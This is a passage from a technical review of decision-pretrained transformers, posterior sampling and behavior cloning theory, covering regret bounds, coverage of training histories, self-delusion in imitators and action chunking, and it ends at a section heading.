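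The random walks for the held-out goals earned an average of 1.1, and DPT averaged 61.5 when given one of them. Perfect play would earn roughly 90, because a typical goal is about nine steps from the starting corner. If the walk had touched the goal, DPT went straight there. A walk that misses the goal only rules out some squares, which probably explains much of the shortfall. Given an expert's record, DPT was close to optimal. AD also did well with expert records, but with random ones it did worse than DPT, because it had learned to play somewhat better than the record rather than optimally.

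Lee and colleagues then had each method begin the held-out tasks with no record at all:

- DPT solved the tasks faster on average than AD and reached a higher final return than RL².
- RL² had trained to adapt within four episodes, so its score comes from the end of those four.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, started from scratch on each task and made no significant progress in 40 episodes.

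PPO's failure here is expected because it takes about 1,000 episodes to learn one of these tasks. The comparison shows how much pretraining can speed up learning on a new task, but it leaves out the resources used for pretraining. The comparison with AD may also be somewhat unfair, because both transformers read 100 steps of history, or one episode, and Laskin and colleagues had found that AD needs two to four episodes.

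DPT could also adapt to changed controls. In one version of the room, the goal stayed in a corner but the effects of the actions were shuffled. From 100 recorded steps, DPT inferred the right policy for all 20 shufflings not seen in training. In another version, it used expert demonstrations of two tasks to put together a route for a third, an example of stitching. In a 3D room with four colored boxes, it learned from camera images more efficiently than AD and RL², although all four possible targets had appeared in training.

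### Labels from reinforcement learning

The simple rule for the Dark Room works only because the researchers knew where every goal was. In the same room, Lee and colleagues also tried using labels from 80 reinforcement learning agents trained with PPO, with records drawn from the agents' earlier attempts. This version did about as well as the one with perfect labels, and combining PPO's labels with random records was only slightly worse in some settings.

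DPT also did better than AD trained on the same PPO data. AD imitates the training histories step by step, including the agent's slow progress, whereas DPT uses the same runs to identify the agent's final behavior. A record cut from the middle of a PPO run is not strictly compliant, because the agent's choices also depend on earlier episodes missing from the record. This seems to have done little harm in this small room.

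In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) have since trained a 928-million-parameter version of DPT on 209 tasks, including robot control, driving and heating buildings. They used the actions of a trained demonstrator for each task as labels, and produced the records by running the same demonstrators with varying amounts of noise. They then tested the model on 46 held-out tasks in ten areas. In eight areas, it did about as well starting without demonstrations as it did with them. It did worse without them in the other two, which both involve handling objects with robot arms or hands. In one of these two areas, the model given demonstrations beat an earlier AD-based model by a wide margin, but it had also trained on about three times as much data. They conclude that such models are good at using information they already have but still limited at exploring.

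### The equivalence theorem

Lee and colleagues proved that an ideal DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling. For a state s and a record D, the best possible prediction of the label is

P(a | s, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × π*(a | s, τ),

where the sum runs over the training tasks and π* is the optimal policy for task τ. By Bayes' rule, P(τ | D) is proportional to three things multiplied together: how common the task is in training, how likely it was to produce the recorded rewards and next states, and how likely the recorded actions were in that task. If the records are compliant, the last of these is the same for every task and cancels out. What remains is the correct probability of each task given its observed results. Posterior sampling draws a task with that probability and takes its optimal action, so it chooses every action exactly as often as the model does.

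The proof assumes that the model reproduces the probabilities in the training distribution exactly, and that this distribution covers every record the model might read. A real network trained on finite data only approximates those probabilities. Lin and colleagues proved that a transformer with enough layers can approximate Thompson sampling on linear bandits, and that supervised training can find such a model. However, their error bound includes a coverage factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the history. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found that trained models fail statistical tests that any true posterior sampler would pass, even when they earn about as much reward as Thompson sampling.

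Tasks with several steps need a further change. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyzed a method in which the agent draws one task at the start of each episode and follows that task's optimal policy until the end. DPT, as used in the Dark Room, instead draws a new action at every step. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a long corridor with a goal at one end or the other. An agent that draws a task once walks to one end and learns which end has the goal, while an agent that draws again at every step may wander around the middle.

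For the theorem, Lee and colleagues therefore gave the model an extra input, a list of states from the same task with the optimal action in each. When the model is deployed, the list instead contains the states and the model's own actions from the current episode. After one step to the left, the model predicts as if an expert had chosen left, and keeps going left. Treating its own actions as an expert's made the imitator fail on the five-armed bandit, but here it is deliberate and lasts only until the episode ends. The Dark Room experiments did not use this version, so the theorem applies exactly to bandits but only roughly to the multi-step results.

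### The regret bound and unfamiliar tasks

Because the ideal model is a posterior sampler, it inherits Osband and colleagues' guarantee. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, its expected regret over K episodes, measured against the best policy for each task, is at most on the order of

C × H^1.5 × S × √(AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The total grows with √K, so after four times as many episodes the bound on the average regret per episode is half as large.

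The factor C accounts for differences between the training and test tasks. It is an upper limit on how many times as common any task is in testing as in training. Suppose 10 percent of the cars in training pull to the left and the rest pull to the right, but in testing the split is even. Cars that pull left are five times as common in testing, so C = 5 and the bound is five times as large as it would be if the splits matched. C is the same kind of ratio as the concentrability coefficient for offline data, but it applies to whole tasks instead of state-action pairs.

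If no car in training pulled to the left, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. It also did not apply to the 20 held-out goals in the Dark Room, which had zero probability in training. DPT's good results on them depended on the network generalizing from 80 squares of a grid to the squares in between, which the theorem does not explain.

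## How pretraining histories limit the learned decision-maker, 2023 to 2026

The equivalence theorem describes an ideal model that predicts correctly after any history. A real Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns from the histories in its training data, and its own choices can soon produce histories of a different kind, even on a typical bandit. If the training histories are random pulls of a five-armed bandit, each arm appears about 20 times in 100 pulls. A competent model settles on one arm, so its own record of 100 pulls may contain 90 of that arm.

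### The history-coverage ratio

Lin and colleagues worked out how much this mismatch can hurt performance. They distinguish the data collector, which chooses the actions in the training histories, from the expert, which supplies the labels. With unlimited data, the model learns the expert's average action given the history. For DPT, this averaged expert is Thompson sampling, as in the earlier two-arm example. For Algorithm Distillation (AD), it is the source algorithm, which both collected the data and supplied the labels.

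With limited data the model makes errors, and the harmful ones occur in histories that the averaged expert would often produce. The error bound therefore contains a ratio that measures how well the data cover those histories. For a run of T decisions, it is

R = E[ Π π_E(aₜ | hₜ) / π_D(aₜ | hₜ) ].

Here hₜ is the history before decision t, π_E is the averaged expert's probability of taking action aₜ, and π_D is the data collector's. The product is over all T decisions, and the average is over the histories the averaged expert produces. If the expert and the collector choose actions the same way, as in AD, R is 1.

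Suppose the collector picks one of five arms uniformly at random, so π_D is always 0.2, and the expert is deterministic, like the UCB algorithm, so it gives probability 1 to a single arm after each history. Each decision then multiplies the ratio by 1/0.2 = 5, so R = 5^T. That is 3,125 after five pulls and 9,765,625 after ten. Random pulls match a particular sequence of ten choices only about once in ten million attempts.

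This is the highest value that R can take with random data on five arms. Thompson sampling spreads its choices, which lowers the ratio. Until its data favor one arm, it also chooses at random, and the ratio does not grow. If it gives one arm probability 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, the next decision multiplies the ratio by 5 × (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²) = 3.25 on average. This factor approaches 5 as Thompson sampling settles on one arm, so the ratio still grows exponentially over a long run.

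Lin and colleagues proved that the total reward of the learned policy differs from the averaged expert's by at most the order of

T² × √R × (1/√n + √ε),

leaving out a factor for the size of the model class. Here n is the number of training histories, and ε measures how far the best model in the class falls short of representing the averaged expert. If R is 10 million, keeping the first term as small as it would be with R = 1 takes 10 million times as many histories. More data does nothing for the second term.

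This qualifies the earlier result that, if the labels are correct, careless exploration is as good for training as careful exploration. That result holds with unlimited data, but with limited data it helps if the data collector behaves somewhat like the finished model.

The bound is a worst case, and trained models have done much better than it suggests. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 histories from five-armed bandits, half with random pulls and half with Thompson sampling, using the best arm as the label. Over 200 pulls, the model's regret closely matched Thompson sampling's. Mixing the data this way also improves the guarantee. Because half the histories come from Thompson sampling, no history can be more than twice as common under Thompson sampling as in the data, so R is at most 2 for a run of any length.

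Lin and colleagues recommend adding such histories where possible. But this requires a working version of Thompson sampling or a similar algorithm, and much of DPT's appeal was that it could learn to approximate Thompson sampling in tasks where nobody can program it. In early experiments, their models also did poorly when the rewards followed a different distribution or the run lasted longer than in training.

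### Training on the model's own histories

The most relevant histories are those that the model itself will produce, but they do not exist until it has had some training. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, therefore generated them along the way. They studied bandits and two business problems, setting prices and ordering stock before demand is known. In all of these, a program that knows the settings of the simulated task can easily calculate the best decision. Training took 130 rounds:

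1. In each of the first 50 rounds, the program drew new tasks and a fixed rule played them. The program labeled every step with the best decision, and the model trained on the results.
2. In each of the other 80 rounds, the fixed rule played a third of the new tasks and the current version of the model played the rest. The labels came from the same calculation as before.

The model's behavior changes as it trains, so each round needs fresh histories. Wang and colleagues kept the fixed rule for a third of the tasks because it generates histories faster than the model does.

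For comparison, other models trained on the fixed rule's histories for all 130 rounds. From round 50 onward, the models that also trained on their own histories had lower regret on test tasks, both in linear bandits and in stock ordering. The same was true of DPT's architecture on 20-armed bandits. Results were similar when the model supplied 34, 67 or 90 percent of the histories, but worse when it supplied only 10 percent.

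Over runs of 100 decisions, the trained models also beat the standard algorithms on all four kinds of problem. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The models had trained on tasks from the same distribution as the test tasks, whereas the standard algorithms started without information about that distribution. The models also explored less, which helps in a short run.

DAgger trains a model on the states its own actions lead to, and this method does the same with histories. The model has to interact with the tasks during training, so this is no longer pretraining on a fixed set of records. It still differs from reinforcement learning because the training signal is the correct decision, not the reward. The interaction is easy because the tasks are simulated, and the simulator's settings reveal the correct decisions. A hospital with old treatment records, however, cannot try the model's choices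 on past patients and doesn't know which treatment would have been best for each of them.

### Actions taken only for information

Better histories do not help if the labels never include a useful action, such as pulling an arm that gives information but no reward. The resulting loss grows with the number of arms. Suppose a bandit has ten arms, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others give none. An eleventh arm also gives no reward, but pulling it reveals which of the ten does.

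Posterior sampling never pulls the eleventh arm, because it is not the best arm in any possible task. It tries the ordinary arms in random order, dropping each one that gives no reward, until it finds the best one. The number of wasted pulls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it averages 4.5. A player who starts with the eleventh arm wastes one pull. With 1,000 ordinary arms, posterior sampling would waste 499.5 pulls on average, and the other player would still waste one.

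A well-trained DPT would behave like posterior sampling here. If the training histories come from random pulls, many include the eleventh arm, and the label is always the arm it revealed. The model therefore learns to use this information when it is already in the history, but not to pull the eleventh arm to get it.

The labels show what someone would do if they already knew the task and so didn't need to gather information. For a player who doesn't know the task, the best choice also depends on how many pulls are left. The eleventh arm is worthless with one pull left, but with two left, pulling it to identify the winning arm and then pulling that arm earns 1, while posterior sampling earns 0.3 on average.

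Supervised learning could handle this case if each label were the best action for a player who knows only the history so far. Such labels are easy to find in this bandit, since the first would always be the eleventh arm. In most tasks, finding them would mean planning for everything the player might learn later, which usually takes far too much computation. RL² doesn't need these labels because it trains on the total reward of the whole run, so it can in principle learn that a pull with no immediate reward leads to better pulls later.

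Too little exploration can do more harm when the action is a number, such as a price. A model that perfectly minimizes the squared error of its predictions chooses the average of the actions that might be best, without any randomness. Wang and colleagues proved that in some pricing problems and linear bandits, such a model keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

For example, suppose a shop's daily sales at a price of p dollars average either 56 − 7p or 36 − 3p, and the two are equally likely. The price that brings in the most revenue is $4 in the first case and $6 in the second, so the model charges the average, $5. But at $5 both formulas give 21 sales, so the results don't show which formula is right. The model keeps charging $5 and loses $7 of revenue a day in the first case or $3 in the second. Choosing at random between $4 and $6 would soon show which formula is right.

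Wang and colleagues did not see this failure in their experiments. They explain this by saying that a trained model's small errors vary its choices enough to produce some information. They add that an occasional random action would also solve the problem.

### Mistaking the model's own actions for evidence

The imitator that kept choosing the same wrong arm of a five-armed bandit treated its own choices as if an expert had made them. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on these records learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. Without the expert's knowledge, the model chooses a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it has found the prize, although the correct probability is one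 half.

The error comes from one factor in Bayes' rule. After an action a with result o, someone watching the expert should judge each possible task θ by

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor makes the expert's choice evidence about the task. A model should leave this factor out when it chose the action itself, but it keeps the factor if it was trained only to predict the expert's records. This is why the model in the earlier two-armed example with an informed expert was too likely to pull a losing arm again.

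More recordings do not solve the problem. If the learner opens box 2 during training but the recording shows the expert opening box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened after opening box 2. The developer could switch to a recording that starts with box 2, but it probably comes from a task with the prize in a different place. Ortega and colleagues point out that this holds even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and results. In 2021 they described learning to adapt from such recordings alone as an open problem.

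The harm from keeping the middle factor depends on what else the model can observe. It is small if a camera image clearly shows what the task is, because the expert's choice then adds almost no information. The harm is greatest when the results are ambiguous and the model can't collect more.

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models with an imagined fast-food assistant. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the assistant answers that there are cheeseburgers, although it has never seen the menu. In the training text, people who wrote such a sentence had usually seen the menu. The model therefore treats its own sentence as evidence for cheeseburgers, and it may repeat the claim after the customer has corrected it. Douglas and colleagues (2024) also give this as a structural reason why a model trained for prediction can fail as an agent, since it treats its own actions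 as evidence of observations that nobody made.

DPT avoids the problem if its records are compliant. The histories that Wang and colleagues' model generated are compliant because the model chose its actions without access to the answers. But existing records often come from people or programs that had more information than the records show.

Optimal-action labels are also hard to get. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that DPT's need for these labels is often impossible to meet in practice, and that recorded histories mix information about the task with the habits of whoever acted. Their alternative uses fixed datasets of mixed quality. One network learns to summarize recent steps in a way that helps predict the next state and reward. A transformer then estimates action values and gives more weight to recorded actions that seem better than usual. The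 researchers report better results than earlier methods, especially with poor data.

This replaces the optimal labels with a form of offline reinforcement learning. The summary is supposed to describe the task, not the person acting, but the network that produces it takes the recorded actions as input. If an informed expert chose those actions, they would help the network predict the rewards, so it might learn to rely on them.

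### Testing for posterior sampling

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 tests can be run without knowing what a model computes internally, because any posterior sampler must meet two conditions that can be checked from its choices.

The first condition is that the model's next choice should depend only on the relevant content of a history. In an ordinary bandit, that content is how often each arm appears and its total reward. Sorting the pulls from lowest to highest reward changes neither, so it should not change the choice. Replacing an arm's individual rewards with others that have the same average should not change it either.

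The second condition, called the martingale property, is that a model's current probability should equal the average of its possible probabilities after the next observation, weighted by the chance it gives each outcome. In the earlier two-arm example, one win on arm 1 raises the probability that arm 1 is better to 0.8. Another pull of arm 1 has a 0.68 chance of winning, which would raise the probability that arm 1 is better to about 0.94, and a 0.32 chance of losing, which would lower it to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as before the pull. If the average were 0.85, the model should already have assigned 0.85.

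Chen and colleagues checked the first condition on 5,000 simulated tasks at a time, using linear bandits and ordinary bandits with two kinds of reward. DPT failed every test, on short and long histories, whether or not the model had collected the history itself. Even the weakest result had about a 0.02 percent probability of arising by chance.

DPT doesn't predict rewards, so it cannot generate the imaginary futures that the second condition requires. Chen and colleagues built two variants that can. The first predicts the best action and its reward, and it failed every test of both conditions. The second learns to continue records of Thompson sampling, much as AD would. It failed all but two of the tests, even though its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards. Earning as much reward as a posterior sampler is therefore not evidence that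 a model is one.

They also rebuilt DPT and the first variant so that the order of the history could not affect the output. The new versions passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others.

These results show that the deviations are real, but they may be small, because with 5,000 tasks even a slight, consistent deviation can be statistically unmistakable. Some of the failures may also be another effect of limited history coverage. A history in which all the low rewards come first would hardly ever occur in training, so a network may handle it badly without doing any worse in normal use.

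DPT's regret bound assumes that the model is a posterior sampler, so it does not strictly apply to these trained networks. Their performance has to be measured in experiments, and it is sometimes better than that of the ideal sampler the theory assumes. In a test with 20 arms and only four possible tasks, Wang and colleagues' model had lower regret than exact posterior sampling, which spent more of its early pulls exploring.

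### Larger models and unseen tasks

The bandit experiments use small models and tasks with known answers. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov and colleagues trained their much larger version of DPT on 709.7 million recorded steps. They scored it on the held-out tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the demonstrator trained for that task. When the model received up to 2,500 steps of demonstration, it scored above 75 in four of the ten areas:

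| Area | Kind of task | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Driving | 102 |
| ControlGym | Control problems | 100 |
| SinerGym | Heating and cooling buildings | 92 |
| CityLearn | Managing energy use | 78 |

These four are among the eight areas where the model did about as well without demonstrations as with them. In the other four, it did not score above 75 even with demonstrations, so similar scores do not always mean that it had learned the task well by itself.

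The model did worse without demonstrations in the two object-handling areas. Polubarov and colleagues suggest that one benchmark may be unrealistic without extra information about the task, and that the other has especially complicated controls and few training tasks. The training records may also have contributed. Adding noise to the demonstrators' actions produced a wider range of histories, which should help coverage. But each demonstrator had trained on the task it was recording, so its actions still contained clues to the right behavior. A model that starts with no demonstrations has only its own actions in its history, and might wrongly treat them as similar clues.

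Polubarov and colleagues also looked for signs of posterior sampling. They gave the model between 0 and 500 steps of demonstration and drew 100 actions each time. The actions varied widely at first and less as the demonstration grew longer. A posterior sampler would behave this way, but so should any model that uses demonstrations, which makes this weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues' tests.

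The training set was small for the model, with less than one token per parameter. Polubarov and colleagues cite language-model research that puts the best ratio at around 20. More data might improve the results, but more records of the same kind would not add labels for actions taken only to gain information.

In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) trained a transformer called LDM-v0 on about 3,000 environments, including robotics, trading and video games. The model reached at least 80 percent of the reference policies' performance in more than 1,600 of them and matched those policies in about 1,000. Kulak tested it mainly on environments from its training set, so the results leave open how well it would learn new ones. The model also always took its top-rated action during the tests, which removes the random exploration that posterior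 sampling relies on.

The labels came from reinforcement learning. For each environment, Kulak trained up to three agents for 3 million steps each and kept those that had improved and performed close to the best. The final version of each agent then labeled every situation it had met while learning. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment with PPO, the histories include an agent's early mistakes, while the labels are the trained agent's actions. Producing this data took 12 weeks on four servers, while training the transformer took six days on two.

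## When copying an expert is enough, 2024 to 2026

Copying an expert on a single known task does not require exploration, because the expert already knows what to do. But researchers had worried that small errors would compound and make cloning's regret grow with the square of the horizon. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that ordinary behavior cloning often does better than this, and that asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on it in general. Their main result assumes that the learner's model can represent the expert exactly. Later researchers studied experts that see more than the learner, experts that make mistakes, and continuous actions.

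### Errors per step and errors per episode

The quadratic bound starts from ε, the share of steps in the expert's episodes on which the learner would choose a different action. Foster and colleagues count episodes instead. Let ρ be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert at least once during an episode. In an invented example, two cloned drivers both have ε = 0.001 over 100 steps:

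- Driver A disagrees at every step of one episode in 1,000, so ρ = 0.001.
- Driver B disagrees at a single step in one episode out of 10, so ρ = 0.1.

An episode without a disagreement loses no reward, and an episode with one loses at most R, the largest total reward an episode can give. The regret is therefore at most Rρ. With R = 100, this bound is 0.1 for driver A and 10 for driver B. The quadratic bound, H²ε, is 10 for both.

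Training is much less likely to produce driver B than driver A, because out of 1,000 recorded episodes, about 100 contradict driver B and only about one contradicts driver A. If some policy in the model class agrees with every recording, it fits the data better than driver B does, so training should not select driver B.

In the older argument, a given number of recordings guarantees a low ε, which in turn guarantees a regret of at most H²ε. Neither step can be improved by itself, but the worst case is a policy like driver A for the first step and one like driver B for the second. Combining the steps therefore gives a bound that is too pessimistic for both policies.

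Counting disagreements by episode also removes the mismatch between the states the expert visits and those the learner visits. The two behave identically until they first disagree, so the probability that an episode contains a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions.

### Why the log loss fits whole episodes

The usual cloning loss, −Σ log π(a | s), seems to treat each step separately. But the probability of a whole recorded episode is

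P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The environment's factors in an episode's probability are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss also makes the recorded episodes most probable. Cloning is therefore a maximum-likelihood estimate of the distribution of whole episodes.

Statisticians already knew how quickly such estimates improve with more data. They measure the gap between two distributions P and Q by the squared *Hellinger distance*,

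D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

where x here runs over all possible episodes. Suppose that a deterministic learner departs from a deterministic expert in 10 percent of episodes. The episodes on which they agree are equally probable under both and add nothing. The expert's versions of the other episodes add 0.1 and the learner's versions add another 0.1, so D² = 0.2.

If the learner chooses among M policies, one of which is the expert's, then after n recorded episodes

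D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Foster and colleagues proved that for a deterministic expert the regret is at most 4R × D², which leads to

regret ≤ 8R log(2M/δ) / n.

The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and a total reward of at most 1, the regret is at most 0.14 with 95 percent probability, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. (A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, but similar bounds hold with other measures of the size of the class.)

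Counting disagreements with the expert gives a similar guarantee if the learner fits every recorded action perfectly. If training stops slightly short of the best fit, that guarantee can again worsen by a factor of the horizon H, while the log loss adds only an error that does not depend on H.

### The rates, and the older quadratic bound

The horizon can still enter through the reward or through the size of the model class. Foster and colleagues give these rates for deterministic experts, leaving out constants:

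| | One set of parameters for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R, whatever the horizon | R log M / n | H R log m / n |
| Reward of up to 1 per step, so R = H | H log M / n | H² log m / n |

Here m is the largest number of policies available for any single step. For the car with five strips and three actions, there are 3⁵ = 243 policies that ignore the step number, so log M is about 5.5. A learner with a separate rule for each of 100 steps has 3⁵⁰⁰ policies to choose from, so log M is about 549. This learner cannot apply what it learned about the edge strip at step 20 to the same strip at step 80.

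The bound of SH²/N that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for S states and N recordings belongs in the bottom right cell, where it is still the best possible. Ross and Bagnell's H²ε also remains correct, because it applies to a policy whose error rate someone has already measured, however that policy was trained. The newer result describes what cloning achieves from a given number of recordings when the policy's parameters are shared across steps, as they are in almost all modern networks. In the bottom left cell, the regret and the reward at stake both grow in proportion to the horizon.

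An expert that chooses among its actions at random is harder to copy. The main term in the regret shrinks only as 1/√n, and with a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can grow as H². In the worst case, even access to the expert during training can't prevent this. The number needed falls to the order of H if no single action changes the expected future reward by much, for better or worse.

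The guarantee also does not hold for some kinds of mismatch between expert and model. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step, a method that minimizes disagreements can again have regret on the order of RHε.

### Why corrections may not help

DAgger's supposed advantage was a regret that grows with H instead of H². Cloning can also achieve this, so Foster and colleagues asked whether corrections could do better still. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, including those that query the expert throughout training, has a regret of at least order H/n. This holds even though one wrong action lowers the total reward by at most 1 if the expert then takes over.

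For example, suppose one drive in 1,000 is entirely on gravel, which requires different steering. After 1,000 drives, there is a 37 percent chance that none was on gravel. In that case, an expert in the passenger seat has had no chance to correct the learner's steering on gravel, and a learner that guesses wrong will later lose reward at every step of a gravel drive.

Corrections can still help in particular problems. With a separate policy for each step, DAgger's bound replaces R with the reward lost to one recoverable mistake, which may be much smaller. In another example, the expert's first move is very complicated, but the second move can repair any mistake in it. DAgger needs to learn only the repair, while a cloned policy has to learn the complicated move. A learner could also identify which expert it is copying by visiting a state that the expert never enters. Foster and colleagues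 call some of these examples contrived, but expect online interaction to have practical benefits that existing theory does not capture.

### Walker2d and Beamrider

Foster and colleagues tested the main prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and on the Atari game Beamrider. The experts were neural networks that acted without randomness. Each copy started with new random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward stayed at 1.

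For a given number of recorded episodes, regret in Walker2d hardly changed as the horizon grew. In Beamrider it fell slightly, possibly because longer episodes contain more examples. These results concern the top left cell of the table because of the rescaling. Without the rescaling, total reward would grow with the horizon, and so would the loss from missing a constant share of it.

Regret did increase with the horizon in two other tasks. In one, a car had to dodge obstacles on the way to a goal, and in the other, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the experts, which needed to be more complex for longer tasks. They used the size of the experts' weights as a rough measure of complexity. Both weight size and regret grew a great deal in the bracket task and only a little in the car task. This fits their theory,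 although weight size is an indirect measure of how hard a policy is to learn.

Training with squared error worked about as well as training with log loss in both Walker2d and the car task, so the choice of loss mattered less than the theory might suggest.

### An expert that sees more than the learner

Robot developers often use an expert whose behavior the learner cannot fully reproduce. In a simulator, they can train an expert that receives the exact position and speed of every joint, then train a second policy to copy it from camera images, because the real robot will have only the camera. If the expert reacts to something the images do not show, no policy that receives only images can match it.

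*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with reinforcement learning directly from the images. In its theoretical model, an observation normally identifies the true state, but with probability δ may be misleading. How much this worsens the performance of the policy that copies the expert depends on whether the effects of actions are predictable.

If they are, a learner that knew the state a moment ago can work out the state now, and each new observation makes it more certain. The total loss from uncertainty over an episode is then on the order of δ, however long the episode lasts. A learner that reads only its last L observations has a further loss of at most the order of

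H × √S × (8δ)^(L/2),

where S is the number of states. With δ = 0.01, each additional observation multiplies this term by about 0.28, so a few images may be enough.

When actions have random effects, earlier observations may be useless for identifying the current state. Song and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which the environment draws a new state at random after every step. The learner then misreads the state at a rate of about δ, however much history it has. Over H steps, the difference between its behavior and the expert's grows in proportion to δH, up to a maximum. If one observation in 100 is misleading (δ = 0.01), a 100-step episode contains one on average.

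Reinforcement learning can do well in such an environment because it does not train the policy to match the expert. Suppose an image leaves it unclear whether an obstacle is on the left or the right. An expert that sees the obstacle always swerves the correct way and never brakes, so its demonstrations contain no braking to imitate. A policy trained on rewards can learn that braking is the best response to that image.

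The experiments used a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, with the last three images as the learner's input. When the simulator added no randomness, cloning did about as well as reinforcement learning on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid. DAgger did best on all three and took less time than reinforcement learning, even including the time to train the expert.

Song and colleagues then varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. They rescaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and adjusted for how accurately each policy predicted the expert's actions. Cloning's regret still rose strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's rose less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such increase in similar tasks where the copy saw everything the expert saw. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that compounding errors come mainly from experts the learner cannot represent, and less from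 too few recordings. The two experiments used different tasks, and Song and colleagues trained with squared error, but the loss is probably not the explanation because squared error did no harm in Walker2d.

Reinforcement learning outperformed DAgger once the movements became unpredictable enough. The researchers added random noise to every action of the humanoid and the dog, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and reinforcement learning's advantage generally grew with the noise. Giving the learner four images instead of two took more computing time. It sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

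DAgger produced better policies when it copied an expert trained with more noise than the robot's own movements had. For a robot with a noise level of 0.2, for example, an expert trained above 0.2 worked better than one trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. An expert trained with more noise tends to act similarly in similar states, so the learner's performance suffers less when it confuses two of those states. The benefit disappeared when the robot's movements had no noise.

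### Continuous actions

A copy can match an expert exactly when the only choices are left, straight and right, but almost never when the choice is a steering angle. If the expert steers 3.00 degrees and the copy steers 3.01, that counts as a disagreement, and a copy like this disagrees in every episode. Then ρ = 1 and the bound Rρ equals R, which doesn't rule out the copy losing all of the reward. It is more useful to ask whether small differences grow.

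Suppose that without steering, a car's distance from the center line grows by 20 percent at every step. The expert steers back by 30 percent of the distance at the start of the step, so 90 percent of it remains. A copy steers back by only 10 percent, so the distance grows to 110 percent. On the center line both steer straight, so recordings of an expert that never leaves the line fit both equally well. If a gust then moves the car by one millimeter, the expert's error shrinks toward zero, but the copy is almost 14 meters from the line after 100 steps.

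In 2025 Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved that exponential growth of this kind can be unavoidable. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, restate their results in terms of stability. A system is stable in this sense if the effect of a disturbance dies away, so that after t steps a disturbance of size d makes a difference of at most C × qᵗ × d, for some constant C and some q below 1. The results cover two cases, both with smooth movements and an expert that recovers from disturbances:

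- If the system is stable even when nobody reacts to its state, there are still tasks in which errors grow exponentially for every smooth policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. (The result allows random actions, but only if the randomness doesn't depend on the state.)
- If the system is stable only while the expert is in control, there are tasks in which this happens to every learning algorithm that receives only the expert's ordinary demonstrations.

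The total loss cannot grow forever, since a policy can do no worse than fail at every step. In practice, the result means that the copy may need to be exponentially more accurate on the recorded states as the task gets longer. In the second case, a better loss function or a larger network cannot remove this requirement.

These recordings have perfect coverage by the usual measure, with a concentrability coefficient of 1. But the learner also needs to know how the expert would act in nearby states, and the recordings may not show that. The results concern worst cases, and Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, shows that an ordinary task may not have this problem.

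### Chunks of actions

*Action chunking* means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before looking at the state again. Robot developers already used it for other reasons, such as coping with slow networks. Zhang and colleagues proved that it can also stop errors from compounding, provided the system is stable by itself.

For example, suppose a robot arm's deviation from its path shrinks to 80 percent at each step without correction. A flawed copy of the expert pushes the arm the wrong way by 30 percent of the current deviation, so the deviation instead grows to 110 percent at each step. If the copy measures the deviation at every step, the deviation more than doubles in eight steps. If it measures once and plans eight pushes, it wrongly predicts that the pushes will help, so it plans each one to be 80 percent of the one before. The pushes fade while the arm's natural stability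 keeps pulling it back toward its path, and after eight steps the deviation is 67 percent of its original size.

Under the theorem's assumptions, if the chunks are long enough, the learned policy's error in use stays within a constant factor of its error on the expert's recordings, whatever the horizon. The required length grows only logarithmically with quantities that describe the system's stability, so short chunks can be enough. The proof assumes that the learned policy is stable in its own implicit model of the robot, as the flawed copy was in the example, but the model need not be accurate.

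Zhang and colleagues tested this using 100 demonstrations on a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate. Predicting many actions but using only the first did not have the same effect, so the improvement did not come just from learning to predict further ahead. The method suited the arm because the policy chose target positions and a fast low-level controller moved the arm toward them, which made the system stable. Chunking worked very badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal without such a controller.

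### Disturbing the expert

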